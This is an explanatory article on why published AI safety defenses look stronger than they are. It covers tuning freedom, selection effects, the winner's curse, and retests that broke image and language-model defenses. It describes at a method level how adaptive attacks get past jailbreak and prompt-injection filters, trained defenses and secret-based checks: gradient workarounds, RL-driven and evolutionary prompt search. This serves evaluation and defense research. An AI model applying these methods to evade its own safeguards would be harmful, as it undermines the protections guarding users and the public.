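# How selection effects and tuning freedom inflate claims about AI safety defenses

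## What does it mean to say that a safety defense works?

A safety defense is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to stop a stated kind of harmful behavior or misuse. Companies add defenses to keep their chatbots from explaining, for example, how to make a chemical weapon. Papers that propose new defenses usually report how often attacks still succeed once the defense is in place. To interpret that figure, readers need to know what the attacks are, how researchers count them, and how many decisions the researchers made to produce it.

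### Attacks and defenses

The older branch of this research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that no person would label it differently. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples, lists practical worries such as a car misreading a road sign or a malware detector passing a malicious file.

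Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, brought other attacks. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is harmed. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm the user, for example by leaking private data or deleting files.

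An attacker can also get past a model's refusals without clever wording by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little more on new examples. Even limited fine-tuning on harmful examples can substantially weaken a model's tendency to refuse, according to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defense for models that write code. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall those parameters after release.

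Most defenses use prompting, training or filtering. (Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, distinguish five types by the stage at which the defense acts.) A prompting defense changes the text around the request. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. A training defense changes the model. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks and train the model to respond to them properly. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the unchanged model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters built at the AI company Anthropic. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a limit.

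### The vocabulary of a test

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The tester takes a list of $n$ harmful goals, attacks the system once for each goal $g_i$, and collects the responses $y_i$. A judge $J$, which may be a person or another model, marks each response 1 if the attack achieved its goal and 0 if it did not:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(g_i, y_i)$$

If attacks succeed on 12 of 100 goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. A lower ASR is better for the defense. Papers differ in how repeated attempts at the same goal are counted, which can change the ASR a great deal.

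A low ASR is weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Testers therefore also measure utility, which is how well the defended system still does its ordinary work. That includes answering harmless requests that sound violent. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Testers also need a baseline, either the undefended model or a rival defense. Sharma and colleagues reported that their filtered system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts (attempts not used to build it), against 14% for the same model without filters. Without the 14% figure, a reader could not tell how much of the 95% was due to the filters. The filters also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the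 system by 23.7%.

A claim also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, limit theirs to an attacker who is the user, sees only the text the system returns, and must succeed in a single message. Somebody who defeats such a defense by fine-tuning the model has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim, because Carlini and colleagues require attacks to stay within the stated threat model. They also require defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

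That assumption separates two ways of testing. A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs collected before the defense existed. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of that defense. Static attacks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, and Nasr and colleagues describe reusing old jailbreak collections as common practice in work on language models.

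### Why the average is the wrong question

Most of machine learning asks how a model does on average. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. The average case is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big],$$

and a tester can estimate it from a few hundred samples. Security asks about the worst case. Write $A(x)$ for all the inputs that the threat model lets an attacker make out of $x$, and the quantity becomes

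$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

Nobody can find the maximum by trying every member of $A(x)$, so the tester runs some attack and reports the worst input it found. A weak search finds little. An ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true vulnerability, and the test alone cannot show how much larger the true value is.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap between ordinary use and attack with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system almost always looks the same as one that never fails. A failure this rare hardly matters in ordinary use. But an attacker searches for the input that causes it and can reuse that input once it is found. This is why they call robustness a negative goal. The defender has to show that no attack gets through, and the only available evidence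 is that people tried hard to break the defense and failed.

"The defense works" therefore means that few of the attacks the authors tried succeeded and the system stayed useful. The attacks were tested under a particular threat model, with a set number of tries per goal and a particular judge deciding which ones succeeded.

### One filter, from design to results table

Suppose a small team builds a filter for chatbots. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team trains a small classifier on several thousand harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones. The classifier gives each incoming request a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious requests. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the request before it reaches the chatbot, and the user gets a stock refusal.

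To test the filter, the team takes 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark and pairs each with a jailbreak from a published collection. It tries each pair once, and a judge model grades the replies. The team also sends 500 harmless requests through the filter to see how many it blocks.

Without the filter, 60 of the 100 attacks succeed on the first chatbot, Model A. With the threshold at 0.9, 30 succeed and the filter blocks 1 harmless request in 500. At 0.5, 12 succeed and it blocks 10. At 0.2 only 3 succeed, but now it blocks 60 harmless requests, which is 12% of them and more than a company is likely to put up with. The team settles on 0.5 and tries two more models. On Model B, successes fall from 35 to 7. On Model C they fall only from 50 to 30. Model C has an unusual input format, somebody suspects a bug in the team's own code, and the deadline is close, so they leave C out. The paper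 prints this:

| Model | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12% | 2% |
| B | 35% | 7% | 2% |

In the abstract the team writes that the filter cuts successful attacks by 80%. Every figure is true.

### Where the team had a choice

The first choice was the threshold, which trades attack success rate (ASR) against utility. The team set it after looking at the same 100 goals used for the results in the table. There is no particular reason to prefer 0.5 to other values, but any filter of this kind needs a cutoff. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's filters, in which a threshold determines which conversations go on to a second classifier.

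The choice of models also affects the result. With model C included, the average reduction is 67%. In real papers, researchers choose their models too, often for decent reasons. Luo and Han ran their main comparison of defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models, because they are cheap to run and because attacks on them often succeed when they are undefended, which leaves more room for a defense to show improvement. They state these reasons and report that the defenses also work on newer models. A reader who saw only the percentage reductions would not know how easy the undefended models were to attack.

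The team used a static attack, a ready-made collection of jailbreaks, when it could have built an adaptive one. Researchers also have choices to make within a single named attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a well-known automated attack that searches for text to append to a request, against one Llama model under several setups that a competent researcher might have used. The setups differed in details such as the template around the user's message and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

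Allowing only one try per goal was another decision. If each try independently had a 12% chance of success on every goal, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries would be $1-(1-0.12)^K$, or 72% for ten tries. Goals differ in difficulty, so the actual figure would be lower, but more tries would still raise it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sandwich defense leaked 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds of attack and 3.8% of the time over 277. A chart of prompt injection across major models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is based on ten attempts by the attacker.

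A hundred prompts is normal for this field. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159, often with no explanation of how the prompts were chosen. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58% for the true rate. Two defenses that score ten points apart on a set that size may therefore be equally effective.

The judge can matter more than any of this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that puts requests into languages with little training data. Its ASR was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a model scored the replies against written criteria for a specific and convincing answer. Of the 50 final replies they examined from one of the three target models, 31 simply translated the request back into English.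 But the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions that attacks create.

That leaves the metric and the summary. Anthropic's two filter papers use different metrics, even though they belong to one line of work. For jailbreaks, the first reports the share of attempts refused, and the second reports the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand test queries. For ordinary traffic, the first reports the increase in refusals, and the second reports the refusal rate itself, 0.05%. A reader therefore cannot subtract one paper's figures from the other's. The invented team could have summarized its results as "80% fewer successful attacks", "down 38 points on average", or "at most 12%". With Model C back in the table, the last becomes "at most 30%".

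Even with only two defensible options each, these eight decisions allow $2^8 = 256$ versions of the paper, and readers see one. Tuning freedom is the range of results that the authors could have reported. If they chose the published version because its results looked good, the resulting bias is a selection effect.

### Nobody has to cheat

Psychologists had this argument some years earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices scientists make while collecting and analyzing data. They simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect, where a test at the standard level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised that rate to 9.5%. Letting the researcher drop one of three experimental conditions, which is roughly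 what happened to Model C, raised it to 12.6%. Combining four such freedoms raised it to 61%. To illustrate the point, they also ran a real experiment with 20 students and obtained a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger. They attributed the behavior to ambiguity about the right choice and the desire for a result, and explicitly not to malice.

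Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choices of analysis can undermine published statistics even when researchers run each test only once, as the invented team did. They write a test result as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices of analysis. A researcher may fix $\phi$ in advance, or may go fishing by running the test under many values of $\phi$ and publishing the best result. Between these lies $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single analysis whose details would have been different if the data had been different. They think most researchers work this way. Model C is an example, because nobody would have looked for a bug if its ASR had been 5%.

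The psychology figures do not carry over directly, because they concern significance tests. Papers on defenses seldom report any measure of uncertainty, so there is no 5% false-positive rate for the choices to inflate. Gelman and Loken also acknowledge that the problem would not be huge where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is good. A fall from 60% to 12% on Model A is large, and forking paths alone did not produce it. They are a much bigger problem when a new defense beats its rival by four points on 100 prompts. But even the large fall was measured on one published collection of jailbreaks. Testing another thousand prompts from the same collection would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show how well the defense works against an attacker who has read the paper.

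## How often have published defenses failed when others retested them?

Since at least 2016, researchers have attacked published defenses, mostly other people's, with full knowledge of their design, and have usually succeeded. They defeated a popular image defense in 2016, ten detection methods in 2017, seven of nine defenses from conference papers in 2018 (one of them only partly), and twelve language-model defenses in 2025. The researchers chose which defenses to attack, and retests can contain mistakes, so these counts should not be read as a failure rate for published defenses.

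### Defensive distillation

An image classifier ends with a softmax, a formula that turns a raw score for each class (a logit, $z_i$) into a probability. The formula can include a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability over many classes, and a low one concentrates it on the top class. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used this to build a defense in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same size. They trained the second network at the same high temperature but ran it at $T=1$. These labels carry more information than usual. For example, a badly written 7 might be labeled 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. The researchers hoped the extra information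 would make the second network less sensitive to small changes in the picture.

They tested the defense with an attack that alters at most 112 pixels to make the model assign an image to a class the attacker chooses. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Both results are for $T=100$, the highest temperature they tried. At $T=20$, which they suggest as a good setting for MNIST, the attack succeeded 1.34% of the time, so reporting the highest temperature made the MNIST result look only slightly better. They also doubted that an attacker could gain much from knowing about the defense.

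*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how to use that knowledge. A network trained at $T=100$ learns logits roughly 100 times larger than normal, to make up for the division by $T$. At $T=1$ that division no longer shrinks them, and the top class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer often rounds the gradient to zero. The gradient is the slope an attack follows to decide which pixels to change, and without it the attack stalls even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of the digits.

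The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), who had co-written the defense paper, published a further test in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They tried the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel in a single step, and found that distillation cut its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. They do not mention the retest. Their result seems correct, because Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also found that this attack fails on distilled networks, even with the logits divided by the temperature $T$, though they could not explain why. But Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. Raising the temperature did not push the nearest adversarial example further away (the correlation was −0.05).

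Distillation did raise the average change needed to reach a random target class on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60 on one of the paper's distance scales, but Carlini and Wagner judged the overall benefit marginal. Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

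### Ten detectors

Many researchers had meanwhile given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered an attacker who did not know a detector existed, one who knew the method but did not have the trained detector, and one who knew everything about the detector.

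Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their authors believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. They found this detector very hard to train, so their training may explain part of the drop. Another method relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, but the difference came from the blank borders of MNIST images, where the attacks disturbed pixels that are almost always exactly zero in natural digits. There was no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

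The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten detectors, but one was harder to beat than the rest. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers disagree. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. If they had stopped there, the defense would have been recorded as surviving the retest. They worked out why the attack's search was stalling and changed its objective, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it had to change the picture about five times as much as before, though still not enough for a person to notice. They call this detector the only defense of the ten that they did not completely break.

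### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation had stopped attacks by making the gradient useless to the attacker, and later defenses repeatedly did the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this pattern. A defense obfuscates gradients if its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient for finding adversarial examples, though all of those examples may still exist.

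They describe three ways this happens. Some defenses insert a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of these digits, so the slope is zero. Other defenses add randomness, such as resizing the image by a random amount, so that a slope computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Others send the image through a long chain of computation, which makes the slope extremely small or extremely large.

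Athalye and colleagues found ways around all of these. Suppose a defense applies a step $g$ that cannot be differentiated but leaves the image nearly unchanged, so that $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker runs the real $g$ to get the network's output, but pretends that $g$ does nothing when computing the slope:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The slope is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough. For a random transformation $t$, the attacker averages the slope over many draws:

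$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference. Nine of the papers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defenses resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of these defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly under attack for five of the nine defenses. The rows use different datasets and limits on the attacker, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

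| Defense | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Some of the original papers already contained warning signs. An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it. Yet the thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy against its full-access attack and only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. The resizing paper ruled out an attack over a larger set of random patterns as "computationally impossible", but averaging over random draws was enough to break the defense.

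The original evidence for one of the seven failures came from a mistake by the critics. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and Athalye and colleagues had reported cutting its accuracy to 0%. Two years later, the defense's first author and one of the critics published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They explain that the critics' copy of the defense left out the averaging over several runs that the original paper specified. To make up for the lost accuracy, the critics had set another value to twice what it should have been. The published attack does not work on a correct copy, and the defense keeps the accuracy originally claimed. A revised attack then cut the accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense still failed.

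Dhillon and Carlini add that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code. In the 2017 retest, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from the papers because the code had not been released, even on request. A similar error there would be much harder to find.

### The defenses that held

The main defense that held up in the 2018 retest was adversarial training, in the version by Madry and colleagues. It trains the network to minimize the worst-case loss instead of the average. During training, a multi-step attack searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss, and the network learns from the result. The network's gradients stay useful to attackers, so later attacks don't need to work around broken ones. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the defense's claimed robustness. Under attack, with each color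 value allowed to move by about 3% of its range, the network classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A standard network gets 95% right without an attack. Even the best defense in the group therefore misclassified more than half the images under attack. Athalye and colleagues also note that the method is hard to apply to larger image collections and gives only limited protection against kinds of change it did not train on.

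Cascade adversarial training, a closely related defense, also held up, though its claimed figure was only 16%. Athalye and colleagues say both defenses were properly tested before publication, which is probably why both claims were modest.

In 2020, as language models were becoming the main concern, Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 image defenses. A public leaderboard called RobustBench now ranks such defenses by how well they withstand standard attacks.

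### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers now test language-model defenses less rigorously than they tested image defenses a decade earlier. In a paper that later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, they retested 12 defenses, chosen for variety, using the methods they thought most likely to work against each. In one method, an attacker model proposes an input, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds, while reinforcement learning trains it to favor inputs that score well. Another is an evolutionary search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

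Nasr and colleagues tested two prompting defenses, Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the text with special symbols. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, chat and files that may contain planted instructions. The benchmark's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against RPO, a prompt optimized to stop jailbreaks, 98% of attacks succeeded.

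Defenses that rely on training did no better when retested. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% with static attacks to 96% in the retest. Attacks succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, another training defense.

The filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through at least 90% of attacks when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the underlying model. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, letting through 71%.

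The last family of defenses relies on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had read the paper. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key, but it did not stop attackers from switching the model to a different task.

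These headline figures leave out a lot of variation between models. An appendix gives results for each defense on several models, and two of the models behave very differently:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search ASR | Median queries to first success (Gemini) | GPT-5 Mini, static ASR | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
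| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

The jump from 1% to above 95% overstates how much protection Spotlighting lost. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone already held the static attack to a 5% success rate. On Gemini, Spotlighting only lowered the static attack success rate from 30% to 28%, so it gave almost no protection even before adaptive attacks were tried. The critics also had several results to choose from, and they put the one with the sharpest contrast in the main text.

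The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so any defense could have scored perfectly on it. The adaptive results for this model are better for prompting defenses than the paper's summary suggests. Nasr and colleagues write that these defenses add no robustness over the undefended model, but the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 75% without it. A gap that size on about 80 scenarios is unlikely to be sampling noise alone, though the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

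Nasr and colleagues also compare the search with the human competitors on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% and the humans in 100%. But a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and hundreds of people may have tried, while the search had a single run. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The paper acknowledges most of these problems. The comparison shows that a crowd with prize money finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it is weak evidence on whether a typical expert beats the search.

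### Other retests, and replies

Other teams have found the same pattern. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defenses against prompt injection and bypassed each one more than half the time, according to a summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). They reached a 100% attack success rate by making three changes to an attack that the defense's own authors had used.

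More recent figures are often lower, though. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack on each defense with the best adaptive one. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average ASR rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points. ASR against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign was at most 50%, well below what Nasr and colleagues found. Researchers proposing a rival defense have no motive to test the older ones leniently, so the difference probably comes from the models and the strength of the attack. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, gave the attacker ten attempts and saw ASR rise by 8 to 40 points over a fixed benchmark. On one model, the fixed benchmark had ranked two defenses in the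 wrong order. Their abstract reports that their own defense still failed on up to 45% of harmful behaviors.

Some defense authors now limit their claims from the start. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a way of training agents against prompt injection and claims robustness only to static attacks. The paper also reports an automated adaptive attack that failed because it got no signal to improve on, and rightly doesn't count that failure as evidence of robustness. Readers still don't know how the defense would do against a determined attacker.

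A few defenses have held up under adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter written in ordinary code, which checks replies before the user sees them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test was about keeping secrets, which suits this kind of filter because the developer knows in advance what it must block.

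*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent, which controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate fell from 4.2% under static attack to 2.6% under adaptive attack. The paper describes this result as preliminary, with a sample of $n=3$. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so the drop suggests noise or a weak adaptive attack.

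### Who picks the targets

The 2017 and 2018 retests did not select defenses by how weak they looked. The 2017 retest covered the earliest papers on a topic, and the 2018 retest covered the papers at one conference that met stated conditions. The failure counts, ten of ten and seven of nine, therefore describe these two small groups reasonably well. But in the 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to stop only attackers without access to the model, so the result could equally be described as seven of twelve, with three untested.

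Selection matters more in the 2025 retest. Nasr and colleagues skipped defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because they said the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defenses work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. Skipping them is reasonable given their stated aim of showing that current evaluations mislead people. But it removes the defenses most likely to have survived, so twelve out of twelve is not a failure rate for defenses in general. Five of the retest's 14 authors also co-wrote the CaMeL paper.

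The main retests come from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four, so the record partly reflects what a few very skilled attackers can do. Skill at breaking defenses does not seem to help much with building them. David Wagner, who worked on the first three retests, co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign, both of which were broken in the fourth. There is probably some publication bias as well, since a team that fails to break a defense has less to publish.

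People also simplify these figures when they repeat them. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defenses because the benchmarks and attacks differ. They claim an attack success rate above 90% only for most of the 12 defenses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites the result as above 90% against twelve defenses, which leaves out the 71% rate against PIGuard.

### Does a broken defense still raise costs?

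A defender can reply that these attackers had more time, skill and computing power than most real ones, and that a defense they can break may still stop or slow everyone else. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and have some practical value.

The paper's appendix gives a rough idea of how much harder the defenses made the attacks. With no defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a working attack. With PIGuard it needed 46, and in 29% of scenarios it found no working attack within 800 queries. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting didn't reduce that share, but it raised the median by only one query. The results from human attackers are harder to interpret. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4% with one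 version of Gemini. In another, PromptGuard appeared to raise it from 9.3% to 23.8%, though a filter is very unlikely to have caused that increase.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense does not increase robustness merely by making an attack take more computing time, such as ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues argue similarly about defenses that a cluster of processors could beat in a day.

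The benefit of raising the median from 13 queries to 46 depends largely on how often an attacker must repeat the search. Someone who can reuse one working input, or copy it from a forum, needs at most one search, so three or four times the effort is no obstacle. But if each target needs a fresh search and the provider closes accounts after 20 suspicious queries, the increase could decide whether most attacks succeed. The appendix does not show how well attacks carry over between targets, because the search treated every scenario separately. Still, a claim only that the defense raised the median from 13 queries to 46, while nearly halving the agent's usefulness, would have held up in the 2025 retest.

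## How much can picking the best result improve a score by chance?

Trying several equally good settings and reporting the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) can, by chance alone, produce a lead of five or ten points on a hundred prompts. Chance can't explain a jump in ASR from 2% to 96%, like the one in the 2025 retest.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize.

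### Ten settings with the same true rate

Let $p$ be the true ASR of a defended model, meaning the rate it would show over an endless supply of prompts of the same kind. A test with $n$ prompts estimates $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 20% and a test uses 100 prompts, the measured ASR has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 points, so about two-thirds of such tests will give a result between 16% and 24%.

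Now suppose the team tries $k$ settings and the true ASR is 20% at every one of them. The measured rates scatter around 20%, and the team reports the lowest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest ASR}]=p-m_k\,\sigma,\qquad m_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The integral is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). In the integral, $\phi(x)$ is the density of the curve at $x$, $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ draws all fall below $x$, and the factor $k$ is there because any draw could be the largest. The curve is symmetric, so the expected minimum is equally far below zero. $m_k$ is about 1.16 for five settings,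 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

The best of ten settings should therefore show about $20-1.54\times 4=13.8\%$. (Without the normal approximation, the answer is 14.0%.) If the undefended model has an ASR of 60%, the team will report that its defense cuts successful attacks by 77%, when the true cut is 67%. Each of the ten tests was fair, but anyone who retests the winning setting with new prompts should expect about 20%, and may well conclude that the defense doesn't replicate.

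*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes regret, which depends only on which option the experimenter picks, from the winner's curse, used here to mean the gap between the picked option's estimate and its true value. All ten settings in the example were equally good, so the choice did no harm and the regret is zero, but the curse is 6 points. Choosing the setting with the lowest score is sensible, but that score is a bad estimate of the setting's ASR.

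### When the settings share their luck

In practice the ten settings usually face the same 100 prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy to block, all ten settings look good together, and choosing between them gains nothing from it. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Each error then splits into a part common to all the settings, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a separate part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Only the separate part affects which setting wins, so

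$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest ASR}]=p-m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

With $r=0.5$, the best of ten should show about 15.6%. The common part still makes the test less accurate, but it averages to zero over many sets of prompts.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the errors in the same way. It studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. In its experiments, the common part made up roughly 40% to 56% of the noise in the measured gains, so 0.5 is plausible, although the tasks were ones like grade-school math rather than attacks.

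The table gives the expected lowest ASR when the true rate is 20% at every setting.

| Settings tried | 100 prompts, $r=0$ | 100 prompts, $r=0.5$ | 400 prompts, $r=0$ | 400 prompts, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 17.8% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 14.7% | 16.3% | 17.4% |

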